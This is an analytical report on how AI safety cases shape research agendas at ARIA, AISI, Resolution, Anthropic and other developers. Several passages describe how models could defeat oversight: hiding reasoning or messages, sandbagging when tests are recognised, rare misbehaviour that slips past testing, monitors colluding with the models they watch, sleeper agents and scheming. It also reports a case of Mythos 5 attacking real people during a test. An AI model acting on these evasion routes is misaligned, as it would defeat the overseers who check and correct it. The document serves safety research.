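ARIA's research strands match these weak points. Theorists look for a mathematical language that can describe physical processes, chance and neural networks together. Computer scientists build tools that let many AI agents produce and check proofs in parallel. Others design ways for people to write and audit specifications, and social scientists study who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. Ammann expects auditing to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because people will then place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions.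 The strands trace to parts of an argument, as a derived agenda should, but ARIA made that argument in a programme thesis rather than in a safety case for a particular system.

ARIA has since changed the programme twice, for different reasons.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised AI to use the tools, and moved the money to the tools themselves. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and he thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money. The safety argument still depended on those abilities, but ARIA no longer had to pay for them.

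The second change was to the claim itself. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because companies had released risky models more openly than the programme had assumed. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under its current funding call, ARIA also has a separate team attack each verified system.

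The new claim has good precedent. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even in a crewed helicopter. The proofs behind such software took so much labour that they were hard to extend to larger systems, and ARIA is betting that AI agents can do most of that labour.

But a proof that software has certain security properties is no longer an argument that a powerful AI system is safe. The agenda kept its mathematical tools when it moved from the old claim to the new one, but dropped the planned demonstrations on physical systems. Ammann also lists how much AI agents can help as an open question, since this depends partly on how aligned and reliable they are. The proof agenda therefore relies on other research to make progress in alignment.

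### Controlling hazards from the design stage

Safety engineers start earlier than any of these researchers. They begin by defining the system and looking for its *hazards*, or potential sources of harm. They remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, record the risk that remains, and have a named person decide whether to accept it. The safety case draws on this record and grows with the system from early development until the system is retired. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends this whole-system approach to AI, including general-purpose frontier models. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises how AI researchers use safety cases.

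A developer who worked this way would need research on decisions made long before a finished model is ready to test, such as how much it helps to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether a new design's extra performance is worth having if it hides the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also want industry standards for how reliable each safeguard must be, like those that car makers follow, and a clearer account of what counts as a hazard. For example, developers often give models slightly wrong goals, and nobody has settled whether such a goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

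Safety engineers have no ready method for judging the risk of the most extreme harms. They usually combine a harm's probability with its severity, but if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, and a reckless project rates the same as a careful one. Feakins and colleagues point to the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop reducing risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is out of proportion to an infinite loss, so people would first have to agree on a finite value for extinction.

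### What AI researchers borrowed and what they left out

Feakins and colleagues reduce the usual case for AI safety cases to four steps:

1. *Fact.* Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. *Premise.* Those industries have useful techniques that can carry over to frontier AI.
3. *Conclusion.* Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
4. *Condition.* If nobody carries over any relevant techniques, the premise no longer matters.

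Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers borrowed the name, basic idea, diagrams and industrial track record of safety cases, but mostly left out evidence from the whole life of the system. In their account, the researchers test a finished model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also find that the researchers treat hazards inconsistently and pay too much attention to a few catastrophic capabilities.

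They also complain that AI researchers sometimes present evidence in place of an argument, and give a good example. Goemans and colleagues claim that a model poses no risk through new kinds of cyberattack, and support this directly with evidence that the developer monitors for such attacks and has procedures to respond. But monitoring shows only that the developer might notice an attack. The argument also needs to show that the developer would notice and respond before the attack did serious harm. The template lists the possibility that the developer would fail to do so as a defeater, but Goemans and colleagues do not try to answer it.

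The overall argument is weaker than its parts. Its condition applies only if *no* relevant technique has carried over, and Feakins and colleagues describe several that have. They show that AI researchers borrowed too little, but that does not make the premise irrelevant. The argument also concerns safety cases used to justify releasing a system. A sketch used to find research questions depends much less on the industrial record, since a question can be worth answering whatever its origin.

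Their own case study shows what a fuller method would add. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, another way of diagramming safety arguments, and starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this goal it places two hazardous events: the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, it divides the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment.

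They argue that developers cannot remove every fact relevant to weapons from the training data. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to help with weapons, but does not fully prevent it, so developers add further safeguards and record the remaining risk. The same training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and someone has to accept that risk explicitly. None of the fourteen problems from the debate sketch involves trading one risk against another in this way.

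The case study is less useful on deception. Its evidence includes a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is encouraging if models behave the same way whether or not they are being watched, but if they can recognise a test, the fall could partly be due to them hiding the behaviour better. Having a box for each stage of development does not settle this, and AISI's sketches leave this kind of gap visibly blank.

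### Whether a research list inherits the omissions

The template for cyber capabilities is a fairly clear example of a research agenda that inherited two omissions from its safety argument. Goemans and colleagues limited the template to decisions about deployment, and all five of their research questions are about how to measure a model or argue about it. None is about how to build a model that is less useful to attackers. None directly addresses how quickly a developer could respond to a new kind of attack, though the general question about defeaters could include this.

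Goemans and colleagues knew that they might have missed some risk models when identifying hazards, and they made this their fifth question. A sketch can therefore also lead researchers to something it lacks, if its authors notice the gap.

Some problems in the template did not reach the list. One of its defeaters is that evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly on, because the company wants to release it. Another is that a company may be reluctant to withdraw a product. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks for the first, but neither leads to a specific research question. Both concern incentives inside companies, while the list is mostly about measurement and assurance methods. They were dropped when the argument was turned into a list, so a more complete argument would not necessarily have helped.

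The criticism that AI researchers only examine finished models does not fit AISI's debate agenda well, because several of its fourteen problems are about training. But none of them is about pretraining data or how the company developing the model makes decisions.

The best reply to the critics is that the sketches were never finished safety cases, and the AI Security Institute warned readers in 2024 not to expect high confidence from them. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) treat the method itself as a subject for research in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. In the accompanying post, Buhl and colleagues list unanswered questions: how to state the top-level claim, which notation works best, how to measure confidence, and how far arguments and tests generalise. They also describe a safety case that changes during development, which engineers could consult when deciding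 whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with robbing a bank.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Hilton and colleagues discuss development, but find little detail in the discussion. They also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The two sides agree more about the top-level claim than the criticism suggests, since the case study also states that nobody has settled which hazards a frontier AI safety case should cover. Until that is settled, the choice of research agenda also remains open.

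Hazard analysis at the design stage also has a practical limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases were made for systems with predictable behaviour and clear specifications, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it. A reactor designer knows before construction that the fuel can overheat, but an AI developer may not know before training that a model will be good at finding software vulnerabilities. Some of the safety case therefore has to be written after training.

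Established industries do not always practise what Feakins and colleagues recommend either. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance, paperwork exercises and confirmation bias as weaknesses of current practice. Confirmation bias also matters for research agendas. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, worries that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Researchers in that position look for the support their argument lacks. Hawkins's remedy includes looking for ways the system may be unsafe, which could produce different research questions.

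This reply explains why some hazards are discovered late, but it does not justify leaving out those that developers know about early, such as weapons information in training data. The criticism gives good reason to think that the derived agendas are incomplete, but much less reason to think that the problems already on them are poor ones.

### A list that does not start from a claim

The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, is an example of a research agenda that did not start from a safety argument. Its organisers collected proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, and from other lists of priorities. They then revised the result over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement. Feakins and colleagues note that the Consensus took its definition of a safety case from the same AI researchers they criticise.

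The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus discusses safety cases in a passage on methods for assessing risk. It recommends that a safety case cover a system's full life cycle and its interaction with the outside world, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want. The agenda is compatible with safety cases, but the organisers did not use one to choose the other priorities, and most of the list would make just as much sense without that passage.

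This gives it much wider coverage, including sexual deepfakes, harm to psychologically vulnerable users, audits of how companies manage safety, and models that anyone can download and modify. The 2026 edition also has a separate section on society's resilience because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased, which people could see without finding a gap in a safety argument.

The disadvantage of a broad list is that researchers can't use it to judge when they have done enough. The Singapore Consensus calls for more reliable ways to draw out harmful capabilities. Goemans and colleagues call for much the same thing, but in their template the result has to show whether a non-expert with the model can match an apprentice. A broad list is more useful to a funder who wants to know which problems exist, but a funder deciding whether a particular result would change a safety decision needs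 a claim to judge it against.

No single claim covers everything, and several of the problems that one agenda leaves out are central to another:

| Starting claim | Evidence it demands | Problems it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training has made the system honest enough for low-stakes research | Proofs about debate, and evidence on exploration, stability and human error | Initial training data, company decisions, misuse by people |
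| The model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk | Tests tied to risk models, human baselines, thorough elicitation | How to build a safer model, and how to keep a capable one safe |
| A powerful system acts only with a proof of safety (ARIA's original aim) | Accurate world models, agreed specifications, certificates | Harms that nobody can model or specify |
| A piece of software has stated security properties (ARIA's current focus) | Machine-checked proofs and attacks by testers | Whether the AI that wrote the software is aligned |
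| Developers have controlled the known hazards throughout the system's life | Hazard analysis, records of design decisions, acceptance of remaining risks | How to tell whether a model is hiding its behaviour |

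## The place of safety cases in the UK AI Security Institute's research

The team that wrote the debate sketch works on one of AISI's eleven research areas. Other teams study topics including cyberattacks, crime, manipulation and the reliability of AI tests. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) names the eleven areas and describes all of them except dual-use science, which concerns scientific abilities that people could misuse.

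AISI says in the overview of its work on solutions that research on safety cases runs "across our teams" and helps it prioritise its experiments. The ten descriptions are a way to check this claim, because in most of them the researchers explain how they arrive at their questions.

### Three areas out of ten

AISI chose its research areas by looking for risks that the most advanced AI makes worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also favoured solutions that a government-backed body is well placed to deliver. It did not use a safety case to choose the areas, so a sketch can influence only what researchers do within them.

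Three areas include safety case sketches among their stated methods: autonomous systems, control and alignment.

| Area | Where its questions come from | Sketches among its methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Attack scenarios, worked out with government security experts | No |
| Criminal misuse | Threat models, worked out with the Home Office and police | No |
| Autonomous systems | Hazard analysis, talks with developers, and sketches | Yes |
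| Societal resilience | Data on how people and organisations use AI | No |
| Human influence | Suspected ways that AI could sway people, tested in user studies | No |
| Science of evaluations | Weaknesses in how researchers measure AI | No |
| Capabilities post-training | The worry that tests understate what models can do | No |
| Safeguard analysis | Attacks on safeguards, and models of likely attackers | No |
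| Control | Gaps in sketches, and other theory | Yes |
| Alignment | Gaps in sketches | Yes |

The autonomous systems team studies whether AI could cause a catastrophe without meaningful human oversight. It starts with methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which begins with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. The team also asks developers how they control AI systems or plan to. It then uses safety case sketches to work out which future abilities would make those measures obsolete, and builds tests for them.

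This is a different use of a gap from the alignment team's. The alignment team looks for a proof or method that nobody has yet, while the autonomous systems team wants to know when an existing measure will stop working. Many of its planned tests pair a safety measure with an ability that would defeat it:

- Developers can read a model's written reasoning, but this fails if the model can plan an attack without writing the plan down.
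- Developers can stop AI agents from communicating, but this fails if the agents can hide messages in ordinary text, or coordinate by guessing what the others will choose.
- Developers can test a model before release, but this fails if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

A model could also get through testing by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaves at random in one run out of 1,000, testers who run it 500 times have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Users who ran the model a million times would see the misbehaviour about 1,000 times. AISI planned to test for this kind of sandbagging and to research more efficient ways to sample rare behaviour.

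AISI does not say which tests came from a sketch, and it lists sketches as one technique among several. The list may therefore not be an agenda derived from safety cases, even though the abilities on it are effectively defeaters. The team's main product at the time was a benchmark of 50 tasks on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The researchers created it by another method, breaking self-replication into smaller abilities and building tests for each.

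The team planned to study whether a model could resist training by controlling which strategies it tries. This work connects closely to the debate sketch, because a model that deliberately avoided some strategies would make the sketch's exploration guarantee much harder to get.

The control team also drafts safety case sketches to find gaps that suggest research directions. The alignment team relies on sketches most, and made writing more of them a research goal. These include sketches about automated alignment, in which AI systems do alignment research themselves. AISI explains that honesty would not be enough there, because an AI system doing research could be "honest but wrong". AISI uses "honest" here in its everyday sense, not the stricter sense used in the debate sketch.

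Two months before the agenda, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out the alignment team's directions without mentioning safety cases. It listed three problems alignment methods must solve together: judging work that people cannot judge efficiently, ensuring that leftover errors do not form a harmful pattern, and getting a model's best performance when it helps people supervise AI. The first two are central to the debate sketch, and the last is close to the exploration problem discussed in the sketch.

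This could mean that the problems came before the argument, but the evidence is weak because the team was probably already working on the sketch. AISI also says in the agenda that its January work on finding inputs that trigger bad behaviour was meant to fill a gap in a safety case for scalable oversight, although it gave this explanation in May.

### Where the other questions come from

The cyber team begins with harmful scenarios and asks what an AI system would need to be able to do in each. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests. These often miss the upper limit of a model's ability, so experts in AI and cybersecurity also work with the model directly to look for that limit. The team also planned to compare its results with human scores and to run experiments in which less skilled people attempt cyber tasks with either an AI model or only the internet.

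This is much the same research that Goemans and colleagues asked for six months earlier in their template for an inability argument, which AISI staff co-wrote. The agenda's cyber section does not mention the template. The researchers may have taken the questions from it, or anyone who thinks carefully about cyber risk may arrive at them. The template also sets a threshold, under which the argument fails if the model raises a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. The cyber team measures how capable a model is but does not say which result would make its release unacceptable.

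AISI's next questions about criminal misuse come largely from the limits of the last experiment. AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crime, such as embezzling from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had another model grade each response as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The grades show whether a model complies, but not how much its answer would help a criminal. The team therefore planned longer tasks, on which it could compare models with people using internet search. It also planned tests with audio, images and video, because the first tests used only text.

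Two areas deal with measurement itself. The science of evaluations team checks the claims and statistics that AISI and others use when they test models. The post-training team tries to draw out a model's full ability, so that governments and developers do not underestimate it. Their work supports safety cases more directly than most, since anyone writing an inability argument would need to cite it.

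The safeguards team mostly tries to break models' refusals, the filters around the models, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from them. One of its benchmarks showed that leading models were surprisingly compliant with requests for harmful multi-step tasks, even without jailbreaks. The team's stated goals for May 2025 repeat, almost word for word, two of the three challenges AISI set out in March: attacks by third parties, and misuse of models that anyone can download.

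The human influence team's work is less closely connected to safety cases. The team studies deliberate manipulation, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. In one experiment, a player questions another over chat to work out their gender, and the player answering may have been told to lie. An AI system can take either role, so the researchers can compare its ability to deceive, and to detect deception, with a person's. AISI considers these abilities an important part of how a loss of control could happen, so the results could eventually matter to an argument about autonomous systems.

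Of the institute's research areas, societal resilience fits safety cases worst. The area was new in 2025, and the plan was to collect data on how people use AI, look for emerging risks and only then design remedies. One listed risk is that many AI agents could interact in ways that destabilise markets. A safety case covers one system in one setting, so a trading agent could have a good safety case and still help cause a crash if thousands of similar agents react to the same news. Researchers who worked only from safety cases could easily miss this risk.

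AISI's job is another reason so much of its research starts from threats. It wants to keep policymakers informed, turn findings into international protocols, and act as an independent technical partner to AI developers. A minister who asks whether today's models help hackers needs a measurement rather than a safety case sketch about a future system.

### How far the claim holds

The phrase "across our teams" comes from the overview of AISI's solutions work, which covers safeguards, control and alignment. Control and alignment use sketches to find research questions. AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse on 29 May 2025, about three weeks after the agenda came out. The phrase would be an exaggeration if applied to the whole institute, because only three of the ten areas mention sketches.

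Counting the safeguards example and the cyber template, AISI had produced or used safety cases in five of the ten areas by the end of May. Goemans and colleagues ended the cyber template with research questions, but AISI does not credit it with shaping the cyber team's plans. The safeguards example is about making test results useful for decisions. AISI explicitly uses safety arguments to decide what to study only in autonomous systems, control and alignment, so three is the better count of the areas where safety cases set priorities. All three are mainly about AI systems that escape human control.

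### From one Safety Case Team to several

*Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) gives a reason for this pattern. Irving started full work at AISI in April 2024, serving as research director and later as chief scientist. Shortly after Irving joined, the institute set up a Safety Case Team, which it later split into several teams.

Irving attributes the split to how well established each risk is. Developers broadly agree on how someone might use AI to build a biological weapon and have safeguards in place, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. People disagree much more about whether and how AI systems could escape human control, and Irving calls alignment "subtler still". When AISI began its research on control, no developer had defences against loss of control, so researchers had to simulate defences before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring, and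 by July 2026 AISI was testing the internal monitors of frontier companies.

On this account, sketches are most useful for risks that have not appeared yet, because there is little else to examine. Once a company deploys a real defence, attacking it will often teach researchers more than imagining how it might fail. This fits the agenda well, and suggests that a successful sketch may become unnecessary if it helps produce defences that others can test.

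Irving's own work moved in the same direction. His technical advising was at first roughly 80% on safety cases and 20% on broader questions, such as statistics and forecasts of AI progress. It gradually became 20% on alignment and 80% on broader work across most of AISI's research teams. These figures describe one senior person's time, so they are a poor measure of how much the institute used safety cases. The 20% on alignment probably also included some safety case work, given how the alignment team chose its problems.

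AISI's website gives a similar impression. AISI has filed three blog posts under "Safety Cases", the first in August 2024 and the last in February 2025. It filed the safeguards example under "Red Team". These labels are weak evidence, however, because the blog omits AISI's most detailed use of the method, the debate sketch, which the alignment team announced elsewhere.

### Resolution and the portfolio of bets

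Irving left AISI in 2026 to move back to the United States for family reasons, and in June he launched a nonprofit called Sequent. In the 15 June newsletter *Import AI 461*, Clark described its plan as a portfolio of research bets that lacked resources elsewhere. After the launch, the founders learned that a friend had started a company with the same name about a month earlier. Two weeks after launching, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Sequent would be renamed Resolution.

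Resolution's founders include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's alignment team. Others came from Timaeus, a research group whose alignment work uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Two of the four people who wrote the debate sketch are now at Resolution.

Resolution's launch post does not mention safety cases. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research in parallel, including scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and *personas*, the clusters of related traits that models pick up in training. Research directors will have a lot of freedom within their areas, and the final list of areas depends on who joins. In Irving's long interview with 80,000 Hours, only the host mentioned a safety case, asking what one for President Lyndon Johnson would have looked like, and Irving responded by criticising the Senate's rules.

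The debate sketch needs all four of its key claims to hold, while a portfolio needs only some of its bets to succeed. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold 24% of the time. Six independent bets with a 10% chance each would produce at least one success 47% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real bets in the same field would tend to fail together, but they show why someone who doubts every available method, as Irving does, would rather spread effort across several.

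The comparison makes the portfolio look better than it is, because a successful bet would not by itself show that a system is safe. A developer with a working theory of personas would still need to argue that the theory applies to its model, that the training preserved the right traits, and that nothing else could go wrong. The argument would fail if any one of these claims were false.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would avoid putting everything into one area even if superintelligence seemed close. Spending on computing power usually has diminishing returns, so the other areas would still be worth some funding. People may also disagree about how close superintelligence is until almost the day it arrives. Researchers will not work well if they expect to lose their jobs as soon as another team pulls ahead.

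Resolution also takes a different approach to coordination. AISI's alignment team used sketches partly so that specialists in different places could work on separate pieces without learning the whole argument. Resolution wants specialists in close contact, with many of them in one building in Berkeley. It argues that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will have very few chances to learn from each other. Irving described the alignment team's work at AISI as a bet on building up the research field, and Resolution's as a bet on using AI systems to do more of the research. Both changes make it less important to set out the argument in writing for outsiders, though neither rules out sketches.

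Resolution's research retains parts of the debate sketch without the safety case format. One example it gives of how its research areas could help each other is the problem of "reachable equilibria". Debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training never reaches them, so Resolution hopes that learning theory and game theory can show which outcomes training will reach. The sketch's first key claim concerns the same problem. Resolution's broader aim is to find principled reasons to expect good behaviour in situations that developers cannot easily control, and a trustworthiness argument also needs such reasons.

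Resolution's agenda is compatible with safety cases, and some of its research problems came from one. Its founders now talk more about *obstacles*, meaning reasons to think that a method will fail, such as obfuscated arguments. They want to publish these as readily as successes. Irving compares them to the known barriers to solving P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Researchers became well known for finding those barriers, even though they were negative results. Someone writing a safety case is under more pressure to find support for the system, and regularly publishing obstacles could correct for that.

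According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million to the new organisation, Resolution, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. For comparison, the Alignment Project, the fund that AISI's alignment team ran, was worth about £30 million.

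### Alignment research at AISI since the departures

It is unclear how much of the old alignment team is left. Resolution names Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts and says that more researchers from the team have joined, but gives no number. AISI still listed alignment as part of its technical research in October 2026, and Irving planned to stay on as an adviser. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving what AISI should do in the years before superintelligence, he talked about testing dangerous capabilities, strengthening developers' defences and advising on policy, but did not mention alignment theory.

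AISI does not appear to have replaced its agenda. The May 2025 document is the only research agenda among its blog posts up to 26 October 2026, and AISI's home page still links to it, although AISI called it a "snapshot in time". The closest thing to a newer statement of priorities is AISI's October 2026 post on best practice, which followed the prime minister's promise to work towards standards for the most capable AI. In it, AISI says which practices developers most urgently need, and hopes that these practices will later inform formal standards. AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers, so it would not create the kind of regulatory pressure that made EDF pay for the Bristol experiment.

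The institute has continued its alignment research, but one recent study started from an accident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

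In Irving's terms, part of alignment has moved from risks that might appear to risks that already have. This question was clearly worth asking even without a safety case sketch. The answer still matters for trustworthiness arguments, because a developer might want to dismiss bad behaviour in a test by arguing that the model knew it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway.

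## Developers' recommended research and their own safety arguments

Anthropic publishes a list of safety problems that it would like outside researchers to solve, and it also publishes arguments about how much risk its own models pose. If safety arguments shape research agendas anywhere outside AISI, they should do so at Anthropic, which produces both.

### How Anthropic made its list

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is for AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but don't know what work they could do now that would be useful to developers later. Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought important, and grouped their answers by category. Anthropic says the list is not comprehensive. It works on some of the problems itself, but included many because it lacks the capacity to take them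 on.

According to this account, nobody started by writing a safety argument and looking for its gaps. Individual items could still have come from such an argument, because people who work on safety at a developer have probably thought about what their company would need to show. In the list's section on control, Anthropic even outlines a safety argument by naming three assurances that a developer could give: lack of capability, alignment and safeguards. These correspond to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments of Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic adds that, when it made the list, lack of capability was the main reason to believe that AI systems posed no catastrophic risk.

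Most of the list fits this outline fairly well:

| Category or item | Assurance it could support | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating capabilities | Lack of capability | Partial: the main stated purpose is agreement among experts about AI's effects |
| Evaluating alignment | Alignment | Good |
| AI control | Safeguards | Good |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | Partial: it helps developers train an aligned model, but they must still show that they succeeded |
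| Adversarial robustness | Safeguards | Good |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | Lack of capability | Good, though Anthropic files it under "Miscellaneous" |
| Governing many interacting AI agents | None | Agents that are each aligned can still fail as a group |

Anthropic's strongest safety argument, and the one it mainly relied on, was that its models lacked capability, but this is where its recommended research matches its argument least. The capability tests it requests are mostly ones that track real effects, with human scores for comparison. It wants these because experts disagree about how good AI systems are and where they are heading, many benchmarks soon stop being informative as models score near the top, and high scores often overstate what a model can do in the real world. Anthropic says that tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons belong in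 secure laboratories, in coordination with governments. That is sensible, but it means that Anthropic is not asking most of its readers for the tests that an inability argument about weapons would depend on.

Unlearning means making a model lose knowledge it learned in training. Researchers can still extract supposedly unlearned information from models fairly easily. Anthropic wants methods that would leave a model almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the material, even after fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. Few items on the list have such a clear criterion for success, which is also the standard an inability argument has to meet.

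Only the item on interacting agents fits none of the assurances. Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive as many instances working together, and worries that poor coordination could cause failures that nobody would find by examining one instance. It suggests using game theory to help design rules and incentives that adapt to what the agents do. Like the market instability that AISI worries about, this problem would not show up in a safety case for a single system.

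### Whether the items trace to gaps

Some of the research recommendations include a brief argument. For example, one way to control an AI system is to have another AI system monitor it. Anthropic points out that the monitor's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the first system misbehaves, either because that system tricks the monitor or because the two collude.

Correlation between a model's misbehaviour and its monitor's errors is a defeater, and it can be a serious one. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and its monitor independently gives the wrong verdict in one task in 100, misbehaviour gets through about once in 100,000 tasks. But the monitor is wrong ten times as often as the model misbehaves, so it could miss every case of misbehaviour and still have the same error rate. Misbehaviour would then get through once in 1,000 tasks, a hundred times as often.

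Anthropic describes a similar gap in methods that monitor a model's internal activity. Developers rarely have real examples of the dangerous output they want to detect, so they have to train the monitor on artificial ones. A developer who wanted to cite such a monitor in a safety case would have to show that it also works on dangerous output that a model produces on its own.

The list comes closest to a safety case in its section on evaluating alignment. Anthropic asks readers to imagine a model that could take extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory, and then asks what could make a developer comfortable deploying it widely. A safety case sketch would break that question into claims. Anthropic leaves it open and suggests research that might help, such as studying how a model's personality affects its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and whether its written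 reasoning reflects the reasons for its answers.

These are good research topics, but Anthropic's list, like the Singapore Consensus, doesn't specify how good a result would have to be. That depends on the claim the result is meant to support, and the list contains no claims. For example, written reasoning that is faithful 99% of the time might be reliable enough for a developer to study common mistakes, but not to rule out a rare plan to sabotage the developer's research. By the test for derived agendas, the list is compatible with safety cases but not derived from one.

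Anthropic's recommended research overlaps with AISI's derived list on the problem of human error in scalable oversight. Anthropic defines R\* as the correct reward for each answer, which nobody can observe directly, and R as the reward that fallible human judges give. If R differs systematically from R\* and the model can predict the differences, training on R rewards the model for exploiting them. Anthropic compares this to a student who knows that an answer is wrong but also knows that the teacher will mark it as right. It wants researchers to use the model's own knowledge to build a better reward, and to set up test cases in which they know R\* and can measure the improvement.

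AISI's team identified the same problem four months later by writing out an argument about debate, and researchers had worried about it for years before either list. Its presence on both lists suggests that an important problem can reach an agenda by either route. Exploration and stability account for seven of AISI's fourteen problems, but neither has its own heading in Anthropic's list. Stability's absence is unsurprising because it matters mostly to debate. Exploration matters well beyond debate, so it is a better example of what a written argument can add.

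### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They start from kinds of risk instead of open problems, dividing severe harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They propose to counter misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities and keeping malicious users from accessing them. For misalignment, they propose training the model well, with AI help in judging its work, and restraining it in case the training fails.

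Shah and colleagues discuss safety cases last, as something that developers could build by combining the methods, whereas AISI's alignment team starts from the safety case and works back to the methods. DeepMind's agenda, like Anthropic's list, is therefore compatible with a safety case rather than derived from one. It is closer to an argument than Anthropic's list is, because each method has a place in a defence against a particular harm, but it omits much the same thing. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks mostly to other work. These risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems where no single one is at fault.

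OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) is more general still. It sets out principles, such as relying on several layers of defence and preferring safety methods that improve as models do. These principles would apply to almost any system, so nobody could trace them to a gap in a particular safety case. OpenAI's published measurements of individual models are more useful here. It has reported, for example, that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Any developer whose safety argument depends on reading a model's reasoning has to deal with that result, and it suggests a fairly specific research question about how to stop the decline.

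### What Anthropic's earlier sketches needed

Anthropic had already written the kind of document from which it could have derived a list. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Anthropic's Roger Grosse, appeared on the Alignment Science team's blog in November 2024, about two months before the list. ASL-4 was a level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and covered models that might be able to cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. An early version of the policy said that for such models Anthropic would need enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that they would not try to undermine its safety measures. (*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model as it works.)

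The policy had therefore named areas of research because a future safety argument would need them, well before AISI published its sketch on debate. Grosse's sketches then made the argument more specific. Grosse stressed that these hypothetical sketches were not official plans and that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage by a model. One sketch relies for confidence on what developers can see inside the model, another on what their safeguards can stop, and a third on what training gives the model an incentive to do.

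The sketches also include a check on the tests themselves, in which a red team deliberately trains a misaligned model and tries to get it past them. The model might be a "sleeper agent" that behaves well until it meets a particular trigger. If the red team succeeds, passing the tests is not good evidence that a model is safe.

| 2024 sketch | What it needs evidence for | Nearest items in the 2025 list | Nearest part of the 2026 risk reports |
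|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Inspecting the model's internal activity would reveal planned sabotage | Understanding model cognition, monitoring internal activity | Alignment assessment |
| Control | Safeguards hold even if the model tries to beat them | Monitoring and detection of anomalies | Claims that safeguards are likely to limit harm |
| Incentives | Training does not reward sabotage or the habits behind it | Errors in the reward, effects of a model's personality | Discussion of training incentives |

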